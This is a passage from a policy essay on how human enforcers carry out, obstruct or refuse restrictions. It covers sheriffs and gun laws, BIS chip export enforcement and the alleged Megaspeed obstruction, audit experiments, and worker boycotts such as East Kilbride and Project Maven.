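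These sheriffs' statements fall somewhere between discretion and refusal. No sheriff can investigate every offence, and one who quietly ranked unregistered rifles below burglary would only be setting priorities. A sheriff who promises never to enforce the law goes further, because he tells residents in advance that they can ignore it. That is closer to open refusal, except that nobody had ordered any of these sheriffs to make a particular arrest.

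The sheriffs argued that the law violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, and that they had sworn an oath to the Constitution. They also said that they answered to their counties because voters elect them. The Constitutional Sheriffs and Peace Officers Association goes further and claims that a sheriff is the highest authority in his county and may block laws he considers unconstitutional.

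The usual reply is that an oath to the Constitution includes the part that gives courts the power to interpret it. A sheriff who thinks a law is invalid may ask a court to strike it down, but the law binds him until one does. State law also creates his office and sets its duties. If each of Illinois's 102 sheriffs could decide for himself, the same rifle might be legal in one county and illegal in the next. Judges have disagreed about the Illinois ban. The state's supreme court upheld it in August 2023, and a federal judge ruled against it in November 2024, though an appeals court kept it in force while the state appealed. This disagreement supports the sheriffs' claim that the question was open, but it also shows that the law was not manifestly unlawful, and a soldier has a clear duty to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders.

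The effect of the announcements is hard to measure. By the deadline at the start of 2024, about 29,000 people had registered a weapon or accessory, in a state with some 2.4 million licensed gun owners. Nobody knows how many people owned something on the list, and many might have ignored the law even if every sheriff had promised to enforce it. The ban on sales depended much less on sheriffs, because gun dealers who kept selling the listed weapons could lose their licences.

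Sheriffs have a much stronger legal position against the federal government. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs and sheriffs to carry out background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Jay Printz, a sheriff in Montana, and Richard Mack, a sheriff in Arizona who later founded the association of constitutional sheriffs, sued. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the federal government cannot compel state and local officers to carry out a federal programme. Justice Antonin Scalia argued for the majority that such compulsion would undermine the states' independence and let Congress take credit for programmes while others bore the costs and the blame. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the Constitution's text contains no such limit and that a national emergency might require local help.

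If Congress passed a law to close certain data centres, *Printz* would prevent it from ordering county police to seal the doors. The federal government could instead offer money for their help, ask the states to pass their own laws, or send its own agents. The ruling does not help an Illinois sheriff who objects to an Illinois law, or allow a sheriff to obstruct federal agents.

### How many people enforce the chip controls

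The US government has few people of its own to enforce the chip controls. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState that relays reporting by The Atlantic. These agents investigate violations involving every kind of controlled export, from chemicals to aircraft parts.

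The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) reported about 150 criminal investigators in June 2025. The average field agent had 23 cases, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations had 6 to 10. Elsewhere, the document gave an average of 26 cases, plus 19 leads. Only 33 technical specialists were available to tell investigators whether an item needed a licence.

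Agents with this much work have to ration it, much as Lipsky described. The bureau acknowledges in its budget document that the workload prevents agents from addressing many potential violations. It asked for 193 more agents to bring the average down to between 6 and 10 cases. If 150 agents have 23 cases each, sharing them among 343 agents gives about 10 each. But this assumes that the new agents would find no new cases, even though finding them is part of their job.

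BIS stations officers abroad to visit foreign buyers and check that goods are where they should be, but published counts of these officers conflict. The 2025 budget document listed 12, in ten cities including Beijing, Singapore and Dubai. The Atlantic reported about a dozen in November, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said 11 at a hearing in February 2026, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. The most recent official figure is 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad, which Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave in prepared testimony to Congress on 14 July 2026 (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

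Kessler did not explain why the number had doubled. He may have counted funded but unfilled posts, or staff other than export control officers. The bureau may also have sent more people. Its 2026 budget was larger than the previous one, and it had told Congress it wanted 30 officers abroad.

The number of officers posted abroad affects how much attention each check can get. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, and that officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of them, or about 1,620. Twelve officers would have had to do 135 each, or more than two a week on top of travel and reports, while 25 would have done about 65 each. All but 54 of the 1,840 checks took place after the goods had shipped, when an officer who finds an empty warehouse can start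 an investigation but can no longer stop the export.

Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million, and increase the number of officials abroad to 65. The request for the whole bureau is $450 million for 2027, compared with $235 million for 2026, and would pay for about 290 more agents, 57 analysts and 38 engineers, according to a summary on Mondaq.

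Congress had not approved this money by late November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million. A draft by Senate Republicans, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would provide $414.2 million. But the Senate had not passed any of its 2027 spending bills. A temporary measure was keeping government spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). For 2026, the bureau had asked for $303 million and received $68 million less.

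Money may not fix the problem quickly. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left the Commerce Department over 18 months, including experts on semiconductors and enforcement. The department also assigned some agents to protect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, usually three or four at a time, according to two former officials. It says the assignments are temporary and that threats against him were unusually high. Four agents are about 2 per cent of the force, but at 23 cases each, they would leave some 90 cases without their usual investigator. More agents would also achieve less if their superiors stopped them from pursuing cases. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports allegations by unnamed insiders that this happened in Nvidia-related investigations. Lutnick's spokesman denies it.

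The bureau's results look much better when judged by fines. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in between three and ten times their cost each year. But a few large settlements can make up most of a total like this. Cadence Design Systems alone accounted for at least $95 million of the 2025 figure. Indictments and arrests rose much less, from 112 to 162.

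An agency that judges itself by the fines it collects has a reason to pursue large companies, which keep good records and can pay. A smuggler with a rented office and a shell company may be more dangerous but have nothing worth collecting. Fines do deter established exporters, who handle most of the goods, but they are a poor measure of how much contraband gets through.

### Two experiments with auditors

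Governments have many possible remedies for shirking, but few have tested them properly. Two of the best experiments concern auditors, whose work resembles that of export inspectors.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports the truth may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different system, involving 473 factories. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their readings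 were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the improvement at the dirtiest plants.

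Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the arrangement mattered more than their characters. Checks and pay changed these auditors' behaviour a great deal, which qualifies Brehm and Gates's finding that supervision has little effect. Supervision may have had more effect here because an auditor's main output is a number that someone else can verify. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

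In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested how the threat of an audit affected theft in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Normally a village had about a 4 per cent chance of a central government audit, but Olken arranged for some villages to learn before they started building that an audit was certain. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, then compared the likely cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

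About 28 per cent of the money was missing in villages with the normal chance of an audit. Making an audit certain reduced this by about 8 percentage points. Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average. Officials in the audited villages gave more of the paid work to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have changed form.

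About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain to happen. The auditors mostly found faults in procedure and paperwork, which rarely lead to prosecution. In the formula's terms, Olken raised *q*, the chance of someone checking, close to its maximum, but *F* stayed fairly small.

Agencies should keep some discretion rather than rely entirely on random checks. Over much the same period, Duflo and her colleagues ran another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator inspected a random group of factories more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that the extra inspections turned up more violations but did not reduce average pollution. The regulator reserved its penalties for the worst polluters, and its inspectors already had some idea who those were. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as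 much as the same number chosen at random would have. Letting customs officers act on their suspicions about particular exporters may be useful for the same reason.

### Why smuggled chips are harder to audit

Both audit experiments involved things that stay in place. An engineer can recheck a chimney a week later, and a road built with too little gravel stays that way for years. But servers can be moved overnight, and dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case could fool a second inspector as easily as the first.

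The researchers also had a complete list of the factories and villages, and could draw random samples from it. Nobody has a list of smuggled chips. BIS can check a random sample of licensed exports, but that sample will not include shipments that never had a licence. BIS could therefore infer little about unlicensed shipments from a low rate of problems among licensed ones.

The sums at stake are also much larger for servers than for roads. A road in Olken's study cost about $9,000, while the 30 servers that Malaysian officers seized in October 2026 were worth over $12 million. Suppose someone offers an inspector 5 per cent of the value to look away, and there is an even chance of getting caught. For the road, the bribe is $450, and a penalty as bad for the inspector as losing more than $900 should deter him. For the servers, the bribe is $600,000, and the penalty would have to be as bad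 as losing more than $1.2 million. Few inspectors earn enough for the loss of a job to hurt that much, so the threat would have to include prison.

The experiments also don't show what happens once smugglers have had several years to study the checks. The nurses in Rajasthan needed only about eighteen months, with some help from their superiors, to get around a machine that recorded when they came to work.

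The Gujarat results are most useful where a company now chooses the person who checks it. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip supplier has to question its own customers, and it has an interest in accepting easy answers, just as an auditor does who wants to keep a client. BIS could randomly assign outside auditors to suppliers and data centres and pay them from a common fund. That would remove an auditor's main reason to please the company, but auditors would still need to know how to tell a real server from a dummy.

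## When superiors hold the enforcers back

An auditor who finds dummy servers can only report them. Someone higher up then decides whether to investigate, prosecute or do nothing. Superiors who obstruct enforcement can therefore defeat a restriction even if every inspector is honest.

The main current case concerns the Commerce Department and its export-control bureau, BIS. Insiders allege that the department's leaders held back investigations of companies that agents suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. The department denies the allegation.

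### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud-computing company with equipment in data centres across Southeast Asia. It bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to CBS News. The Department of Justice (2026) published the official account, a joint statement with Commerce, on 17 November. Most of the other information comes from unnamed officials. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays what some of them told The New York Times, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* carries a Bloomberg report based on others.

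| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation of Megaspeed | Official statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect the company | Official statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emails the BIS agents on the case | Unnamed sources |
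| Following weeks | BIS staff have to clear contacts with Nvidia through Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS | Unnamed sources; BIS says it works "by the book" |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department asks BIS to pause its work | Unnamed sources; officially, Justice "took the lead role" |
| During 2025 | Investigators take stalled Nvidia-related leads to the FBI | Unnamed sources; Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's spokesman denies any interference |
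| Before late November 2026 | BIS agents serve as Lutnick's bodyguards | Commerce confirms temporary assignments; details from unnamed sources |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS issues its rule on remote access to computing | Published rule |
| 20 November 2026 | Commerce's inspector general opens an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips | RedState |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist | Published rule |

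The case had been dormant for months. In early November 2026, press reports about personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive turned it into a political scandal. The blacklisting came about two weeks later.

The main dispute is over what happened in the second half of 2025. According to Bloomberg's sources, Teter first called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of the Megaspeed executive. It had not. Teter then wrote to the agents and asked one of them for a meeting, saying that Kessler had given him permission to contact them. The agents declined and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book, an instruction they acknowledged.

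The exchange would count in Kessler's favour if not for what followed. The same sources say that in the following weeks staff had to send every request for information from Nvidia through him or get his approval first, a condition that applied to no other company. They also had orders not to mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary in messages to outsiders. The timing is suggestive but proves little, because Bloomberg could not establish whether Teter had asked Kessler to do anything about the investigation.

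BIS replies that it enforces the rules aggressively and that enforcement is at an all-time high. Lutnick's spokesman calls the allegations of interference "completely false". Nvidia says it talks to officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance, and that it tries to resolve claims of diversion promptly. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says Washington never answered its offers to discuss the matter. It also says Singapore closed its investigation earlier in 2026 without acting against the company.

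An investigator would have plenty to ask about the records. Nvidia gave BIS a count of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and Bloomberg's analysis of trade records suggests that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses. Malaysian records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest processors in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it blocked further sales. An agent free to investigate could have asked Nvidia whether the processors came from earlier orders or from a reseller, both of which are possible.

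In a closed interview on 1 December 2026, Huang told two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had diverted nothing. But he now accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

### How superiors can stop willing enforcers

Reliability was earlier the product of *w*, the chance that an enforcer tries in earnest, and *m*, the chance that an earnest attempt succeeds. Obstruction from above adds a third factor, *p*, the chance that superiors let the attempt go ahead:

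reliability = *w* × *m* × *p*.

Suppose 95 per cent of investigators try, 60 per cent of earnest attempts would succeed, and superiors let one case in five go ahead. Reliability is then about 11 per cent. If better training and equipment raised *m*, the success rate of earnest attempts, to 90 per cent, reliability would rise only to 17 per cent. If superiors instead let four cases in five go ahead, it would rise to 46 per cent. A survey of the investigators' attitudes would miss the problem because it would measure only *w*, the share who try.

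Superiors can lower *p* without ordering anyone to drop a case. The reported rule on contacts with Nvidia would have done this. Agents could keep the file open, but they had to get an official's signature for each question to the company, which held the sales records they needed. The company's lawyer could telephone that official. One of CBS News' sources said Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. Another said 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia's executives.

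Control over staff is a less precise way to hold enforcers back. The Atlantic's sources, quoted by RedState, said that BIS agents joined Lutnick's security detail after members of his regular detail quit, and that they travelled on his private jet and guarded his homes. This reduced the time available for investigations, which affects *m* more than *p*, but nobody has shown that it delayed any particular case. A wish to protect Lutnick from threats explains the assignment without any wish to protect smugglers. Personnel decisions can also influence the staff who remain. In January 2026 the head of a BIS office that had effectively barred Chinese passenger cars from the American market resigned. Commerce would otherwise have reassigned her, according to *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (2026). BIS said that the staffing changes would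 strengthen the office, but her colleagues may have concluded that work like hers was risky.

Superiors also decide what happens to a finished investigation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bring an administrative case, refer the matter to prosecutors or recommend adding the company to the Entity List. If it does none of these, the restriction has had no effect even though the agents did their jobs.

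The insiders' account has some weaknesses. People who anonymously blame their bosses have an interest in appearing willing to enforce the rules, and some of the failures may have occurred lower down. In June 2026, well before the scandal, the department's inspector general completed an *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concerning China. According to Parker Poe's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026), the audit found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong.

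General disorder could explain some of the rest. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that staff turnover of nearly 20 per cent and slower reviews cut the number of licences BIS processed by about a quarter. That created billions of dollars in export backlogs and held up chipmakers' own sales, which would be surprising if the bureau were run for Nvidia's benefit. In late July the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) was already asking Lutnick and Kessler about delayed licences. But disorder should have affected investigations of every company, and the insiders describe a special rule for one, which somebody must have chosen if it existed.

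The departments defend their record by citing 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump and an eighteen-fold rise in penalties. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) notes that none of the 17 is known to be a Megaspeed defendant. A department can prosecute many smugglers and still spare one large customer, so the totals do not refute the allegation. Some of the prosecutions may even support it, if they began with leads that frustrated agents took elsewhere.

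### What a second agency could and could not do

The FBI can investigate smuggling without Commerce's permission, and its agents do not work for Lutnick. CBS News' sources said that BIS investigators turned to the FBI when their own cases stalled, and that this led to prosecutions over billions of dollars' worth of chips. They gave the Super Micro case, which began at BIS, as an example. A former law enforcement official said that agents don't normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up".

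A second route can greatly increase the number of cases that go ahead. If Commerce's leaders let 20 per cent of cases go ahead and the FBI takes up half of those they block, 60 per cent go ahead. The agents who used this route were complying with the restriction by going around the people who were supposed to direct its enforcement. Their superiors may have seen them as disloyal, but BIS has the power to refer crimes to other agencies, and the rule the agents were trying to enforce was still the law.

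The Megaspeed case went to the Justice Department too, with less success. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Justice asked BIS to pause in late 2025, and BIS made no further progress even though it had enough evidence to act. Such requests are common and often sensible. Prosecutors worry that a separate civil investigation will alert suspects, or produce inconsistent witness statements that a defence lawyer can use. According to Stanciuc, some officials also thought that Teter's emails had breached procedure and might taint the case. That would have given Justice a good reason to take it over. The drawback was that BIS, the faster agency, stopped while Justice built a case to a criminal standard of proof. More than a year later, neither agency had announced any charges.

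The FBI also could not put a company on the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending that company controlled goods. The government can add a company on reasonable suspicion, without a trial. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Under the export regulations, a committee from several departments decides on additions by majority vote, so the other departments could in principle outvote Commerce. But Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS publishes the result. It is unclear whether the committee ever voted on Megaspeed.

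Sources told CBS News that Lutnick's department had added no companies to the list in the 18 months before then. That figure seems too high, because BIS added a group of companies in October 2025. Even a 13-month gap would be unusual for a list that BIS used to add to several times a year.

Nvidia's own "no sell" list was a weak substitute for an Entity List entry, which would have bound every exporter of the listed goods, including the hardware partners through which Nvidia sold. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed went on buying chips after June 2025, and he has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. A trade expert told The Atlantic that even the entry BIS finally made may leave Megaspeed able to buy many types of AI chip.

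Singapore had the opposite problem, which shows that an agency with its own powers can still fail if another agency controls the evidence. Its police could detain and question people, and they held the Megaspeed executive's passport for eight months, but they needed American help to trace the servers. The government asked for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

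The FBI and the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments all answer to the president. If a department head blocks a case, a second agency can still pursue it, but a president could stop the case in every department at once. Adding a third or fourth federal agency would not remove that risk.

### Regulators' independence in China and the United States

Proposals for a treaty to limit advanced AI often depend on national regulators that can stand up to their own governments. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would give such regulators the power to stop training runs and revoke licences. Sceptics reply that this could not work in China, where regulators sit inside a hierarchy that the Communist Party controls. If the leadership or a powerful province wanted an AI company to succeed, they argue, the regulator would gradually learn to overlook its violations.

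China's record partly supports this. During its campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments that depended on heavy industry under-reported emissions. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed gauze into the air monitors, and a court later sent several of them to prison. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local governments. So the sceptics are right that local regulators give in to pressure, but a regulator with no independence can also be very strict when the central government wants it to be. Chinese regulators moved faster than most independent agencies would have when they halted the record-breaking share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start.

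The American case suggests that the sceptics' argument applies more widely than they intend. BIS is legally no more independent than a bureau of a Chinese ministry. The president appoints its head with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him at will. Formal protection may not help much. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve fixed terms, but Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Hanson said Trump gave no cause.

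The two countries differ more in what happens after a regulator gives in to pressure. In the United States, insiders at Commerce talked to reporters, the inspector general opened an evaluation, and members of both parties demanded records. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Lutnick to preserve documents on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. Chinese officials who leaked a comparable story would risk prison, and no opposition party could hold a hearing. The Party's inspectors can expose provincial officials who disobey, but not the leadership they report to.

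These American checks were slow, however. BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and blacklisted it 17 months later. The New York Times had reported on the investigation in October 2025, but it took a scandal about an executive's private life to get the company blacklisted, and a treaty cannot rely on such scandals. Whether foreign inspectors can see the evidence for themselves may matter more for a treaty than whether each national regulator is independent. China already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to some of its civil nuclear sites, although its nuclear regulator belongs to a government ministry.

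### Setting priorities or obstructing enforcement

Defenders of political control reasonably argue that voters elect a president, not an investigator, and that someone accountable to voters should decide how to use a small staff. An agent working on one case may not know that his questions could expose an intelligence source or upset trade talks. American law gives officials wide latitude over enforcement. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, though it left open whether they could do so when an agency abandons its legal duties altogether. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from ordinary judicial review. A superior who tells investigators to leave a company alone is therefore unlikely to have to justify the order in court, unless he took a bribe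 or otherwise acted corruptly.

Since the law settles so little, the distinction has to rest on other features of the instruction, first of all whether it covers a class of cases or a single company. Akin Gump's *President Trump Places His Early Mark on Export Controls* reports that in 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would favour civil measures over criminal charges under the law on foreign agents, and that it disbanded a corporate enforcement unit. This may be unwise, but it did not single out a beneficiary. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, report that BIS also had a general policy of limiting contact between its staff and industry. If the rule about Nvidia just applied that policy, it looks much more innocent, but Bloomberg's sources insist that it was unique.

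An open instruction is also easier to defend than a private one, because outsiders can object to it. Congress and the public could do so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *Trump Administration Weakens "Aggressive" Export Controls and Threatens National Security* recounts a Financial Times report that the administration had told BIS to ease "aggressive" controls. That was a general policy, but people outside the government learned of it from a newspaper. If an official is told in conversation to check with the boss before calling Nvidia, people outside the office have nothing to challenge.

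A superior's reason for holding enforcers back should relate to the purpose of the law or the best use of staff, and the superior should have no stake in the result. The New York Times has alleged that Lutnick tried to weaken the chip rules in a way that would have helped a planned data centre in Malaysia. The centre's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The allegation is about the writing of rules, not the Megaspeed investigation, but if it is true, Lutnick should have left both the rules and the investigation to someone else.

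Perhaps the most useful test is whether investigators may keep collecting evidence. A superior can give a case low priority but keep it open, then move it up if something worse comes to light. If he stops investigators from asking questions, he loses the facts he would need to rank the case properly.

By these tests, the reported limits on contacting Nvidia and mentioning Megaspeed were obstruction, if the sources are right. They applied to named companies, nobody announced them, and they cut off evidence. The Justice Department's request for a pause was probably not obstruction, at least at first, though it became harder to defend as months passed without charges. The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is a different kind of failure. An Entity List entry creates a new restriction, and declining to create one does not stop anyone from enforcing the old ones.

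The same is true of renting computing power to Chinese companies. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell complained in a letter to Lutnick that Commerce had left this route open despite warnings. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. Until November 2026, a Chinese company training a model on Megaspeed's servers in Malaysia might have been doing nothing illegal. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule for BIS to issue, which suggests that the White House no longer wanted to leave the matter to Commerce.

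Some of the missing evidence may soon come out. CBS News reported that Lutnick was due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. Scott has also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has issued since January 2025. BIS uses these letters to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer, and Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. A letter would have been quicker than blacklisting and would not have needed a vote by other departments. If Kessler or his staff wrote down in the autumn of 2025 why they sent Nvidia neither a letter nor their own agents' questions, the reason they gave will be important evidence.

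## Workers and company staff as enforcers

The people who repair, load or run a technology can stop it by refusing to work, whereas an investigator at BIS can do little about a suspect shipment if his superiors won't let him ask questions. Workers sometimes act without any government asking them to. In the 1970s, Scottish engineers refused to repair jet engines for a dictatorship, although the British government allowed the work. Staff can also obey an order their employer thinks is mistaken, as they did at the AI company Anthropic in June 2026. They can even overturn a decision by their own board, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

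### When stopping work is enough

Workers have most power at a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain or process where a few people can stop the whole. Even there, they have little power if the employer can find someone else by Monday. Suppose *n* workers refuse a task, replacing each of them would cost the employer *R*, and giving in would cost it *G*. The employer then has a financial reason to give in when

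*nR* > *G*.

Replacing twelve engineers at $500,000 each would cost $6 million, so they could win a dispute over a $5 million contract, but probably not one over a $50 million contract. Rare skills raise the cost of replacing each worker (*R*), and good organisation raises the number who act together (*n*). Organisation also protects each worker, because an employer will hesitate to sack one person if thousands of others will walk out.

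Workers who impose a restriction against their employer's wishes need all these advantages, and being able to refuse the task without losing their livelihood also helps. Workers carrying out a government order need much less bargaining power, since they have legal support and usually their employer's support too. They mainly need the technical means and a belief that the order is valid. Undoing a restriction takes as much bargaining power as imposing one, but willing workers may be easier to find because staff often stand to make money from the forbidden work.

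### East Kilbride, 1974 to 1978

In September 1973, Hawker Hunter jets bombed Chile's presidential palace as General Augusto Pinochet overthrew the elected government. A few days later, union members at a Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, passed a motion condemning the new regime. By then, their plant was the only one in the world that serviced the Hunters' engines, according to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018).

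The following March an inspector and shop steward named Bob Fulton saw from his next job card that the engine belonged to the Chilean air force. He refused to work on it, and his colleagues backed him. According to the Scottish newspaper The Herald, Fulton was a churchgoer in his late thirties, and many of the plant's customers were military. A general objection to arms work therefore does not explain the boycott. The Chilean engines were probably a small part of the plant's business, which would have made them easier to refuse. Jacobin's *Workers Can Halt the War Machine* (2024) reports that 3,000 members of the engineering union took part. One of them, John Keenan, later said, "The only reason we could do what we did was because we were organized."

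The boycott was stricter than official policy. Britain's Labour government stopped new arms sales to Chile in 1974 but let existing contracts continue.

The workers held out for four years. Then the engines, which had been rusting at the plant, disappeared one night, according to Pajiba's review of a documentary about the boycott. The socialist group Workers' Liberty says that managers, the Labour government and the union's own officials had pressed the workers into ending the boycott. It adds that the workers reassembled the engines with loose bolts and stored them outside without protection from corrosion. If so, some of them had moved from refusal to sabotage, which was more dangerous because a pilot could die flying with an engine that only looked repaired.

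For decades the workers did not know whether they had achieved anything. The Scottish union federation STUC now credits them with grounding half of Chile's air force, while Jacobin's 2018 article says they grounded most of it. Both sources sympathise with the boycott, and its real effect is hard to establish. Pinochet's soldiers and secret police could arrest people without jets, and he stayed in power until 1990.

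### Australia's uranium bans, 1976 to the early 1980s

Miners dig up uranium, railway workers or lorry drivers move it, and dockers load it for export. Any one of these groups could in principle stop exports if the mining company had no other route. In the 1970s several Australian transport unions tried to do so, partly because they feared that the uranium would end up in weapons.

The first test came in May 1976, when Jim Assenbruck, a railway worker in Townsville, followed his union's policy and refused to handle wagons carrying materials to the Mary Kathleen mine. *The 1970s anti-uranium campaign*, an article from the socialist organisation Solidarity, says his employer sacked him, while another Solidarity article says it only suspended him. In both accounts, a rail strike won him his job back. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, then negotiated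 a deal that let transport continue.

In early 1978 dockers at the major ports voted 3,486 to 0 to reject uranium shipments, according to *The struggle against uranium enters the labour movement* in the campaigning newspaper Green Left. The unanimous result may reflect how the union held the vote as much as what its members thought. If they voted by a show of hands, some dockers may have hidden their doubts, as Kuran's theory of public preferences would predict.

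The dockers also did not want to act alone. Green Left's *How Labor betrayed anti-uranium movement* reports that in October 1979 their leaders said the bans depended on other unions making similar pledges. Two unions with members in the uranium mines had already said they would not pull those members out. On 30 November union officials voted narrowly against industrial action to enforce the ACTU's anti-uranium policy. The dockers were in much the same position as the battalion commander in the earlier game, who was willing to refuse only if he expected the other commander to refuse too.

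The unions split largely according to what their members stood to lose. Uranium was one of hundreds of cargoes for a docker, but a uranium miner who refused to dig it might have no job. Builders also stood to lose work. Green Left's *How a mass movement defeated uranium strategy* reports that in March 1979 two unions said they would keep defying ACTU policy by letting members prepare the site of the new Ranger mine.

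The bans caused delays and stoppages for about five years but never closed the industry. Lot's Wife, a student magazine, says that they cut Mary Kathleen's profits by two-thirds between 1980 and 1981, but the world price of uranium was also falling steeply, so the bans were not the only cause. Work began at new mines in 1979, and from 1981 some uranium from the small Nabarlek mine was being exported, according to *The Australian anti-uranium movement*.

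The campaign group WISE International also blames Bob Hawke's Labor government, which sharply increased the penalties for unions that took industrial action over social issues. Hawke had been president of the ACTU during the early bans. The August 1977 newspaper report *Labour, unions, ecologists set for uranium battle* describes him calling for a referendum on uranium while the unions argued. As prime minister, he could raise *F*, the penalty for refusing, for all the unions at once.

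### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. The following spring more than 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

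Google's workers had few of the protections a union provides, but its AI engineers were scarce and rivals were eager to hire them. The contract was also small for a company of Google's size, although executives hoped it would lead to bigger ones. In the formula's terms, *R* was high and *G* was fairly low.

The protest restricted Google far more than it restricted the Pentagon. Other companies, including the data-analysis firm Palantir, took on the work, and Maven grew into a widely used military system. In the East Kilbride case, by contrast, Chile had nowhere else to send its engines.

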